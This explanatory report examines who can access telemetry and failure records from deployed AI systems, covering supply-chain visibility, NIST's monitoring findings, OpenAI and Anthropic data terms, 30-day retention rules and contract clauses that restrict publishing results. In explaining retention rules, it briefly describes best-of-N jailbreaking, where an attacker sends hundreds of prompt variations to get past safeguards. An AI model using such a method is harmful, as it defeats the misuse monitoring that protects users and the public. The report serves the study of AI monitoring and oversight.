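# Who gets access to performance and failure data from deployed AI systems under commercial contracts

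## What deployed AI systems record and who can hold the records

Most companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy access to a model under a commercial contract rather than build their own. A model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code or decisions. Each use can leave a record of the question that went in, the answer that came out and any error message. These records are the main evidence of how well a system works outside the laboratory and how often it goes wrong. Several companies usually stand between the model and the people it affects, so the records are spread among them. The contracts between those companies largely determine who may keep, read and share the records, though some laws override the contracts.

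Telemetry is the records that a deployed AI system produces in use: inputs, outputs, actions taken, errors, safety flags, user corrections and usage counts. Failure data is the telemetry that shows a system doing something wrong or harmful, plus the complaints and investigation records that people write afterward. A system can cause harm that its telemetry doesn't mark as a failure, in which case a complaint may be the only sign.

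### The kinds of record

The most basic record is the prompt and its output, such as a caseworker's request to summarise an applicant's payslips and the resulting summary. A model working as an agent, which means it can take actions through other software, also issues tool calls, which are structured requests to run code, send an email or look something up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls, including orders to trade cryptocurrency.

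Error logs record technical faults, but not wrong answers that arrive on time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer whose account forbids data storage gets an error when calling a Bedrock model that requires it. The customer's software can log that error. Safety flags come from classifiers, smaller programs that screen traffic for misuse. For all but a few OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

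User corrections are an easily overlooked kind of data. Anthropic examined 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and found that in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. A customer's logs could show that the tool behaved differently, but only Anthropic could explain why. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes a widely read analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, that used 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls to argue that the tool had declined. Anthropic then confirmed the decline and gave three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction that shortened its answers.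 The explanation came about seven weeks after the first of these changes.

### One request through the supply chain

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to help decide housing claims. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It bought the tool from an integrator, a company that builds products on other companies' models. The integrator rents the model from a cloud host, which runs it on its own machines. The company that trained the model is the developer. When a caseworker asks for a summary of an applicant's payslips, the model mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one and reports an income more than four times the true figure. The caseworker relies on the summary, and the agency refuses the claim. Ten weeks later, a tribunal reverses the refusal.

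The agency's file holds the payslips, the summary, the refusal and the ruling. No one else in the chain can connect the wrong figure to its effect on the applicant. But the agency normally cannot see the text that the integrator's software added to the request, such as instructions to the model or extracts from the benefit rules, and it may not know which version of the model answered.

The integrator can log all of that, along with any edits the caseworker made inside the tool, but whether it does depends on configuration. For example, AWS's kit for building such applications produces detailed logs only if the builder turns on a "verbose mode", according to AWS's *Security*.

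The cloud host's machines process the whole prompt and the whole answer under the integrator's account. What remains afterwards depends on the model and on the customer's settings. AWS stores nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, however the customer has set the account. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and it does not share them with Anthropic. Some customers can get an exemption, called zero data retention, under which nobody stores the inputs and outputs once the model has answered. (How long each party may keep records is otherwise a matter for the standard terms.)

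The developer of a model that makes a mistake may hold no record of it, but developers' access to records can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Developers had never seen customers' data for any earlier model on the service. AWS now lists that sharing mode as a legacy setting with no effect and does the reviewing itself.

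A developer sees far more when customers call its own service directly. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that such a vendor logs each call with its input, output, time, session and account. The vendor does not see the agent's tools at work, the customer's other software or the effects in the world. This assumes too much about sessions, because Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group separate requests to its public service into sessions. Anthropic sees traffic from thousands of customers, which no agency or integrator does, but it could not tell whether the trades that Claude ordered went through or whether a person later checked the output. In the benefits case, such a developer might notice that payslip summaries confuse weekly and monthly pay across many customers, but it would not learn that someone had lost their housing money.

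Each actor can usually see only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works.

### Why pooling matters

Scattered records matter most when failures are rare. Say that the payslip error occurs once in 10,000 uses and that the agency makes 2,000 uses a month. It should then expect 0.2 errors a month, and its chance of meeting at least one is

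1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%.

An agency that uses an AI system 2,000 times a month, with about one error in every 10,000 uses, sees no errors in most months. The combined records of 500 such agencies would show 1,000,000 uses and about 100 errors a month. In a given month, about 409 of those agencies would see no error, 82 would see exactly one, and nine would see two or more, so hardly any of them would have grounds to suspect a pattern from their own records.

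Pooling also makes changes in the error rate easier to detect. If an update to the model doubled the rate, the pooled count would rise from about 100 to about 200, while chance alone typically moves it by about ten. A single agency's chance of seeing an error would rise from 18% to 33%, a change nobody there could tell from bad luck. Small samples also limit what a developer can learn before release. As *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out, a deployed model often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its developer tested, so a behaviour that never appeared in the tests can still appear in use.

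This calculation assumes that failures occur at random and that somebody recognises each one, but real faults often cluster. According to InfoQ (2026), the Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume sessions left idle for an hour. A programmer who never took long breaks may therefore have missed the bug while a colleague kept running into it. A customer who encounters a fault repeatedly can spot it alone, but other customers get no warning unless someone combines their records.

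A company may also hold a pool of records without being able to read all of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers on and off in the late summer of 2025. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the company's own tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The privacy rules behind Anthropic's study of agents exclude any group of actions that comes from too few customers, so a failure confined to a handful of deployers could be missing from the pooled data.

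### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official account of these obstacles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards body, published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report groups by theme the comments made at three online workshops and excerpts from 87 papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal officials, another had 26 invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and the other had 157 people who joined through NIST's AI Consortium. NIST puts the number of outside experts at about 200.

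The organisers' method is suited to listing difficulties, but no one measured how often each one stops data from being shared. They did not record the sessions, the quotations come from notes, and the speakers are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell a developer's complaint from a customer's.

Rao and colleagues name an "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps that affect every type of monitoring. Attendees asked what companies should report up and down the supply chain, and when. They spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and one said that organisations cannot see what outside applications do with their data. The NIST team draws on earlier work on developers' transparency to point out that a developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Some obstacles are technical, such as logs spread over many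 machines, and others concern motive. Attendees mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one observed that "much relevant information is proprietary."

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warns that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and that "privacy commitments to enterprise customers may block sharing information". The NIST team quotes this sentence without its ending, which limits the information to "use cases or customizations". Still, a description of a failure is often of little use without the use case in which it happened. Missing contract terms can also prevent sharing. Pratt and Tanjaya note that a cloud host may be well placed to gather feedback about a model from many customers but lack the agreements with other businesses that would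 make this lawful. Their account is a credible report from people in the trade, but neither work counts how many contracts are like this, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

### When the records can support a claim

Anyone who obtains the records still has to work out what they prove. In the position paper *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues argue that data collected for monitoring or legal compliance cannot support comparisons between systems, though people often use it that way. Their worked example is the self-driving car.

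The most common problem is that failures are counted without a record of how much the system was used. US crash reports for automated vehicles don't include the distance driven, so a company with a large fleet will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. The same applies to the benefits tool. If one product draws 40 complaints over 400,000 claims and another draws 10 over 20,000, the first has more complaints but a lower rate, at one per 10,000 claims against one per 2,000. Researchers who had Waymo's mileage, 7.14 million miles with no human driver, could calculate crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. Even then, as Lin and colleagues note, the comparison holds only for similar roads and conditions, and showing a difference in the rarest and most serious crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

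Outcomes can also be missing from the records. The integrator's log contains the payslip summary but not the tribunal's ruling, which is in another organisation's files. If an applicant never appeals, the error isn't recorded anywhere. One paper that the NIST team quotes describes the correct answers needed to check a system in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

Selective collection skews the data. If a host keeps only the traffic its classifier flagged, nobody can later use those records to estimate how much the classifier missed. A NIST attendee remarked that pop-up surveys tend to reach only unhappy users. Counts of user interruptions may also reflect something other than failure. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, while the experienced users also let it act without approval more often.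 A rise in interruptions might therefore mean that the tool got worse or that its users became more experienced.

Operational records can support a claim about performance if whoever makes the claim first specifies what counts as a failure, how many uses could have produced one, which conditions the claim covers, and how events get into the records. Lin and colleagues call such a specification an "evaluation contract", though it has nothing to do with contract law. If an agency checks a random 500 of its 2,000 monthly summaries against the payslips and finds ten wrong, it can say that about 2% of that month's summaries were wrong, give or take sampling error. It cannot claim the same rate for another agency whose applicants have different papers. One well-documented case is enough to support the weaker claim that a given failure can happen.

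The company that operates a system usually has the best data on exposure and failures, but it also has an interest in the result of any count. Lin and colleagues would keep the operator involved and ask for open methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data. They have not tested this scheme. They also leave open how well an argument built on cars applies to other systems, although the denominator problem does not depend on the type of system.

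### Who wants access, and what for

Deployers want the records to find the cause of a fault and decide whether to keep relying on the product. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev that when a change is unannounced, customers have to guess whether the problem lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. Deployers need logs of their own use from companies further up the supply chain, as well as warnings about failures that other customers have already had.

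A regulator needs counts of harms from many deployers, with the denominators to turn them into rates, to judge which harms recur across companies, how serious they are and whether the law calls for action. Any one customer's logs are less useful for this. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments are well placed to combine this information and link it to risk management, and it recommends specific data points for them to request. Some laws already require companies to report serious incidents.

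To measure how common harms are and check developers' claims about their own products, independent researchers need data that the developers have not selected for them. Little of this data is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with use and impact after release among the most opaque subjects. The index added indicators and companies that year, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, found that more information than ever is public on how people use AI, but that the public still has no way to know how common harms and serious incidents are.

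## How standard commercial terms divide the data between developer and customer

OpenAI uses three documents to set the terms for data from its business services. The services agreement sets out who owns the data and what OpenAI may do with it, a data-processing addendum covers personal data, and the technical documentation gives the retention periods. Anthropic has a similar set, and customers who buy through a cloud host must also deal with the host's terms.

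### The OpenAI Services Agreement

ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, dates OpenAI's current services agreement to 1 January 2026. The agreement's terms on owning outputs and deleting data match those of edition v.050125, which took effect on 31 May 2025 according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The version that the US General Services Administration approved for federal buyers on 30 April 2026 also keeps the data clauses of v.050125, with one addition.

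Clause 4.1 covers "customer content", meaning the inputs a customer sends and the outputs it receives. The customer keeps its rights in the inputs and owns the outputs, but OpenAI does not promise to keep a copy or hand one over. The clause does not cover the rest of the telemetry. OpenAI's documentation uses the term "system data" for account details, metadata and usage statistics that contain no customer content, and the agreement gives the customer no right to see them. If two agencies receive the same wrong answer, neither has a claim to the other's record, because clause 4.4 excludes responses generated for other users.

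Under clause 4.2, OpenAI may use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. In the federal edition, OpenAI also promises not to use the content for commercial advantage, and not to train models on it except for the customer's own benefit.

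These promises protect customers' secrets but limit what OpenAI can learn from failures. If the integrator in the benefits case had bought its model directly from OpenAI, OpenAI could probably examine the mistaken payslip summary to help that integrator, since this is part of providing the service. It would need consent to use the same summary to make its next model better at reading payslips. The agreement doesn't define where helping one customer ends and improving the service begins. However, clause 9.3 lets OpenAI use any feedback customers give it about the service without restriction. A customer who reports a fault therefore gives OpenAI information that it can use freely, but gets no right to hear what OpenAI finds.

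Clause 4.3 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suitable for its purpose. OpenAI does not guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. It does warrant that the service will work largely as its documentation describes, but to rely on that warranty, a customer needs records showing how the service behaved. Liability is normally capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For agents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the user responsible for setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. These terms prevail over the agreement if the two conflict.

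A customer can ask for OpenAI's latest independent audit report once a year (clause 5.2). The auditor examines security policies and controls, so the report may help a customer judge whether its data is safe, but it won't show how often the model misreads a payslip. Clause 2.3 comes closest to requiring a performance warning. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give notice of termination. The agreement doesn't specify whether a drop in accuracy would count.

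OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. It may also keep "Abusive Customer Content", meaning inputs or outputs that break the agreement's restrictions on use. There is no similar exception for records of the model's mistakes, so OpenAI normally has to delete them.

Neither edition requires OpenAI to tell customers about failures others have encountered, disclose error rates, keep logs for a minimum time or show a customer the safety flags on its own traffic. Customers don't have to report wrong answers either. An addendum for customers in OpenAI's federally accredited environment requires them to notify OpenAI if they detect a notable spike in severe abuse, but this covers misuse, not accuracy, and OpenAI doesn't have to report anything in return. The agreement also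 excludes third-party rights, so the applicant who lost their housing money could not use it to obtain anything.

Part of the reason for this omission is that customer content counts as confidential information, so OpenAI could not simply pass one agency's transcripts to another. A general warning that revealed no customer's data would raise fewer problems, but the agreement doesn't require one.

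A customer who wants better access has to negotiate it in the order form, the document that records the purchase, because clause 16.2 ranks the order form above the agreement. Terms that the customer puts in its own purchase order have no effect.

### The data-processing addendum

A data-processing addendum sets out how a supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require such terms. Under OpenAI's addendum (2025), in force since January 2026, the company acts as the customer's processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's instructions unless a law requires otherwise.

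The addendum is of limited use to an investigation because it covers only personal data. That includes an applicant's payslip but not the integrator's general instructions to the model. OpenAI must report a personal data breach without undue delay, but a breach here means a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. If a model mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one, that is not a security failure, so the addendum does not require OpenAI to report it.

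The customer can also inspect OpenAI's handling of personal data, at most once a year, at the customer's own expense and only as far as data-protection law requires. The results are OpenAI's confidential information. If an applicant asks OpenAI for their data, OpenAI may refer the applicant to the customer. When the contract ends, the customer can choose to have its personal data returned instead of deleted, which would help an investigator if the relevant records still existed. Where the service lets the customer choose retention periods, the customer is responsible for choosing lawful ones.

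### Thirty-day logs and zero data retention

The agreement sets no retention period while the contract runs. The documentation for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call a model, says that OpenAI by default logs all API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, for example under a court's preservation order, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect the service or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and safety classifier results.

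OpenAI keeps these logs to catch misuse, and the customer has no general right to a copy during the contract. Within the 30 days, the logs could show exactly what the model received and returned. After that, an investigator depends on other records, such as the data that some features store in order to work, which OpenAI calls application state. One part of the API stores responses for at least 30 days by default, and another stores conversations until the customer deletes them. An integrator's technical choices can therefore determine whether a record of an error still exists after 30 days.

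Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and it does not work with every feature. Even with zero data retention, an image that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material goes to manual review, and a machine may hold an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours. Another setting, modified abuse monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets other features store it.

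Even under zero retention, OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) permits the company to keep safety metadata for healthcare customers indefinitely, including classifier types, dates, counts and confidence scores. This metadata could show when a classifier was triggered and with what confidence, but not what anyone asked or what the model answered. It would be of little use for investigating a wrong income figure, because that is not misuse.

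Zero retention applies to OpenAI and does not stop the customer from logging its own requests. The same guide makes healthcare customers responsible for monitoring their users and backing up patients' data. They may lose little evidence under zero retention if they keep good logs, but there may be no record if they assume that OpenAI has a copy.

### Anthropic's terms and a cloud host's

ConductAtlas found the 17 June 2025 version of Anthropic's Commercial Terms still live on 21 October 2026. As in OpenAI's agreement, the customer owns the outputs, but Anthropic makes the transfer of ownership depend on the customer's compliance with the terms. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", according to the clause ConductAtlas quotes, whereas OpenAI also rules out using customer content to develop or improve its services in other ways. Customers can switch on a setting that lets Anthropic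 learn from their data, including through training.

Buying through a cloud host changes who holds the records. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology behind Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI gives Anthropic no access to customers' inputs or outputs. For the most capable models, however, Anthropic may process this data on the customer's behalf. The host may not provide this access in practice, even where the terms allow it. AWS, for example, does not share its 30-day records of Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic.

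A customer who uses Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock has to read both companies' terms to find out where a record might be. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for Amazon's platform, and Amazon's policies also apply to the customer. If a model gives a wrong answer, Amazon may have the transcript even though the people who could explain the answer work for Anthropic.

### Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026

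On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it designated "Covered Models". The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

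The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organisations with zero retention, whether they bought from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep zero retention for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they used the new ones. On Microsoft's platform, this meant opening a separate subscription. Data retained on Amazon's and Google's platforms now stays with those companies.

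Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which may look harmless, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of customers' login credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour.

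By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company also said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would.

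Many customers still objected. Businesses in regulated industries told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Some handle legally privileged material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see these. They wanted their own staff to do any human review. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, raised a different concern when it called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". A government can demand monitoring data only if a company has kept it.

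OpenAI accepted much of Anthropic's argument but made the opposite commercial choice. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced on 19 August that the company would keep zero retention for its most advanced models. It agreed that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing checks examined interactions one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal. The data is still kept, in storage that customers who use the system must set up and control.

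*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed course on 1 September after pushback from enterprises. The company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Anthropic planned to phase it in from autumn 2026.

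The 30-day retention rule remains the default, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under it from 9 November. Until the new safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this option. An integrator can extend it to its customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

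Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it would have missed without 30 days of data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The reasoning is plausible, and the fact that a rival with a commercial interest in zero retention accepted it is some evidence in its favor. But both companies designed their classifiers to detect misuse rather than wrong answers, so the classifiers wouldn't flag a caseworker's request for a payslip summary, even if the summary was wrong. The move to customer-held storage may be more useful for failure data. According to The Stack, customers will be able to store the logs under their own retention policies, so they could keep them long enough to investigate an error that surfaced late.

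### An error found on day 45

Suppose the benefits tool misreads the payslip on 8 September 2026 (day 0). The applicant appeals, and on 23 October (day 45) an adviser preparing the case spots the wrong income figure. The tribunal will not rule until 17 November (day 70).

The retention setting determines what the agency can find out. We assume that the integrator's logs follow the same setting as the cloud host's, and that no classifier flagged the request. The six-month log comes from a clause that the agency negotiated with the integrator, and it covers the full prompt, the answer, the model version and any edits. On 23 October, the parties hold the following records.

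| Party | Zero retention | 30-day retention | Negotiated six-month log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Payslips, summary and refusal | Payslips, summary and refusal | The same, plus a right to the integrator's log |
| Integrator | No prompts or answers | Requests since 23 September | The full request of 8 September |
| Cloud host | No prompts or answers | Requests since 23 September | Whatever its own setting preserves |
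| Developer | Nothing from the request | Nothing from the request | Nothing from the request |

If the integrator had bought directly from the developer, the developer would be in the cloud host's position.

Under zero retention, the agency can prove that the summary was wrong, but not why. If it submits the payslips again in October and gets a correct answer, it still won't know what happened in September. The integrator may have changed its instructions since then, or a newer model may have replaced the old one, and even the same model can answer differently on a second try.

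With 30-day retention, the record of the error expired on 8 October, 15 days before anyone knew they needed it. The logs still contain a month of recent traffic, and at 2,000 uses a month, the chance that they include another example of the error is again 18%. The integrator could look for one in its own log, but would have no general right to search the host's.

The six-month log keeps the original request until 8 March 2027. Investigators might find that the integrator's software cut off the line stating the pay period before the request reached the model, which would point to the integrator, or that the model received the line but did not use it, which would point to the model. The agency cannot tell which happened from its own file alone.

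Once they know the cause, they can search for other applicants whose payslips produced the same error. Six months of logs would contain about 12,000 requests. If the error occurs once in 10,000 requests, there is about a 70% chance that it affected at least one other applicant in the logs. The agency could search its own files for these people under any of the settings, but someone would have to compare thousands of summaries with the payslips they were based on.

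### Privacy against evidence

The best argument for short retention is that it protects the people described in the data. Nearly all of the 12,000 requests are free of this fault, but each contains details of someone's income. A thief, a careless employee or an opponent in a lawsuit could get at all of them, and the people concerned gain nothing from the extra copy unless something goes wrong. Deletion is the only protection that doesn't depend on everyone with access behaving well. A bank or law firm that can't get zero retention may have to do without the best model. A customer that needs evidence can keep its own copy, alongside the files that show what happened next.

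The case for longer retention is strongest when the person harmed did not choose the retention setting. Wrong decisions are often discovered through appeals or audits, which take months. An agency that selects zero retention reduces its privacy risk but may also discard evidence against itself. Anthropic's argument about attacks also applies to rare faults, which may be visible only in the combined records of many customers.

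Storing the data with the customer resolves part of this dispute, because the developer can monitor for misuse without taking custody of it. But this leaves open how long to keep the records, and the evidence stays with a party that may have made the harmful decision. The right period depends on how long errors take to surface. For the benefits tool, where a tribunal rules after ten weeks, a 30-day log would be gone by the time of the ruling, but a six-month log would still be available. Some laws set minimum periods regardless of the contract.

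The parties can also keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The agency's case file lacks the integrator's instructions, the extracts from the benefit rules and the model version, which contain little or no personal data. If the integrator kept these for six months with a reference number for each request, investigators could reconstruct most of what the model received without anyone keeping a second copy of the payslips. This works only if the agency's file preserves the exact documents it submitted and the agency is willing to hand them over.

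## Clauses that stop customers and testers from publishing results

A customer that keeps good records can measure how often an AI system fails, but its contract may limit whom it can tell. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefits agency buys the model directly from the developer. It wants to publish the 2% error rate from its check of 500 payslip summaries so that other agencies can look for the same fault. Four kinds of clause could stop it from publishing.

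### How the four clauses work

A confidentiality clause limits who a party may tell about what it learned from the other party. In OpenAI's services agreement (v.050125), the clause covers documents marked confidential and anything else that "should be reasonably understood by Recipient to be confidential". It doesn't mention performance results. It probably doesn't cover the agency's error rate, because the agency calculated the figure from its own files, and information a party develops independently is exempt. But if OpenAI's engineers told the agency why the model misread the payslips, the agency would probably need permission to publish the explanation.

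Under the publicity clause of the same agreement (clause 10), neither side may "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Companies mostly want such clauses to control the use of their names in advertising, but read literally, this one also requires an agency to get permission before announcing whose model made its errors. The agency could publish the error rate without naming the supplier, but then other customers wouldn't know whether it applied to the model they use.

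Some contracts ban publishing benchmarks, which are tests of a product's performance. Database specialists call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s his tests made Oracle's database look slow, and Oracle then barred customers from publishing test results without its consent. Other database companies copied the clause. The May 2026 terms of Luma AI, which sells a video generator, forbid users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026). "Performance information" is broad enough to include a plain error rate.

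The fourth kind of clause restricts the testing itself. OpenAI's customers may not try to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, extract data except by permitted means, get around rate limits or bypass safety measures. The customer can compare 500 summaries with the payslips without breaking these rules, but it might break several by sending thousands of hostile prompts to see whether the safeguards hold. It has to judge for itself whether outputs suit its purpose, yet it may be unable to check the safeguards thoroughly without breaking the terms.

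### Who has to comply, and what a breach costs

These clauses bind anyone who accepts the contract, including an outside tester who opens an account and clicks "I agree". OpenAI's customers are also responsible for any breach of confidentiality by their employees and contractors. A journalist who receives the results without accepting any terms isn't bound by the clauses, though trade-secret law may still apply.

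Buying through an integrator can add a second set of restrictions. DataRobot sells a platform for building AI applications on other companies' models. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) holds customers to the model developers' terms as if they had bought from those developers directly.

OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks its terms, and may end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days. Normally neither side can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, unless a party breaches confidentiality or the customer breaks the restrictions on testing. Even then, the 12-month cap on liability applies unless the breach amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a deliberate publication was wilful. It can also seek a court order to stop the disclosure. For an agency that relies on the tool every day, suspension would probably hurt more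 than paying damages.

A former customer may have more freedom to publish, because Clause 11.4 does not list the confidentiality clause or the publicity clause among the provisions that outlast the contract.

### What courts have said

US courts treat online terms as contracts and generally enforce them when a user has clicked to agree, according to *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026). It is less certain that a court would enforce a ban on publishing test results.

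In the best-known ruling, from 2003, a New York state court ordered the antivirus software maker Network Associates to stop using wording that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The state's attorney general had sued, and the court found the wording deceptive, but it did not hold that every such ban is void. In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act would probably protect a person who pays for a video generator, but probably not a company or public agency.

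There is little evidence of how these clauses are enforced for AI specifically. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce their terms of use. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these terms are enforceable, partly because copyright does not protect most of what a model produces. A confidentiality promise in a signed business contract is more likely to be enforceable, since it doesn't depend on copyright. The legal database company Fastcase is suing Alexi, an AI legal research company, and the law firm Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) explains that a judgment could indicate how courts read broad licence terms such as "no publication". However, that dispute is about licensed data, not test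 results.

Arbitration is one reason to expect few court rulings. OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to a private arbitrator, and Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms they studied. They warn that clauses like these slow the development of the law.

A clause can stop a customer from publishing results even if no court would enforce it. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research which found that void terms still deter people, and they suggest penalties for companies that use such terms. When the customer is an agency, its lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing, because the agency would bear the cost of a dispute while other agencies would get most of the benefit of publication.

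### How US law let hospitals speak about faulty software

Hospitals faced this problem with electronic health record software, which holds patients' charts. In 2015 the news organisation Politico obtained 11 contracts between hospitals and six large vendors. All but one of the contracts had a clause that could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public. The vendors said they rarely invoked such clauses and used them only to protect intellectual property.

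The next year, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which required vendors to allow discussion of their software as a condition of federal certification. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme and published the detailed rule in 2020. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so the main vendors take part.

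The rule protects communication about six topics, which eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the vendor's business practices in exchanging health records
- the way in which a user has used it

Accuracy is not on the list, but a hospital that reports how often an alert was wrong is describing its experience of using the software.

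For some purposes the protection has no exceptions, even for confidential information. A hospital can always report hazards and adverse events to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations. It can also always tell government agencies about cybersecurity threats and unlawful practices, and make any disclosure the law requires.

For other communications, such as a journal article, a vendor may impose only five kinds of restriction. It may control what its own employees and contractors say, and it may keep secret the parts of the product that users don't see. It may protect its intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary and never in a way that prevents fair use of copyrighted work. It may forbid people to alter screenshots or share more of them than they need to make their point. It may also restrict testers from sharing what they learned only by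 helping to develop the product before release. A hospital can therefore publish an alert's error rate, but the vendor could stop it from publishing the formula behind the alert.

An old clause that breaks the rule can still deter people from speaking, even though vendors may not enforce it. The rule therefore requires vendors to remove the clause when they next renew or change the contract, and to write to customers every year until then to say that they will not enforce it. In its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, the health-records vendor ModMed acknowledges that it cannot restrict communication about the six topics except as the rule allows.

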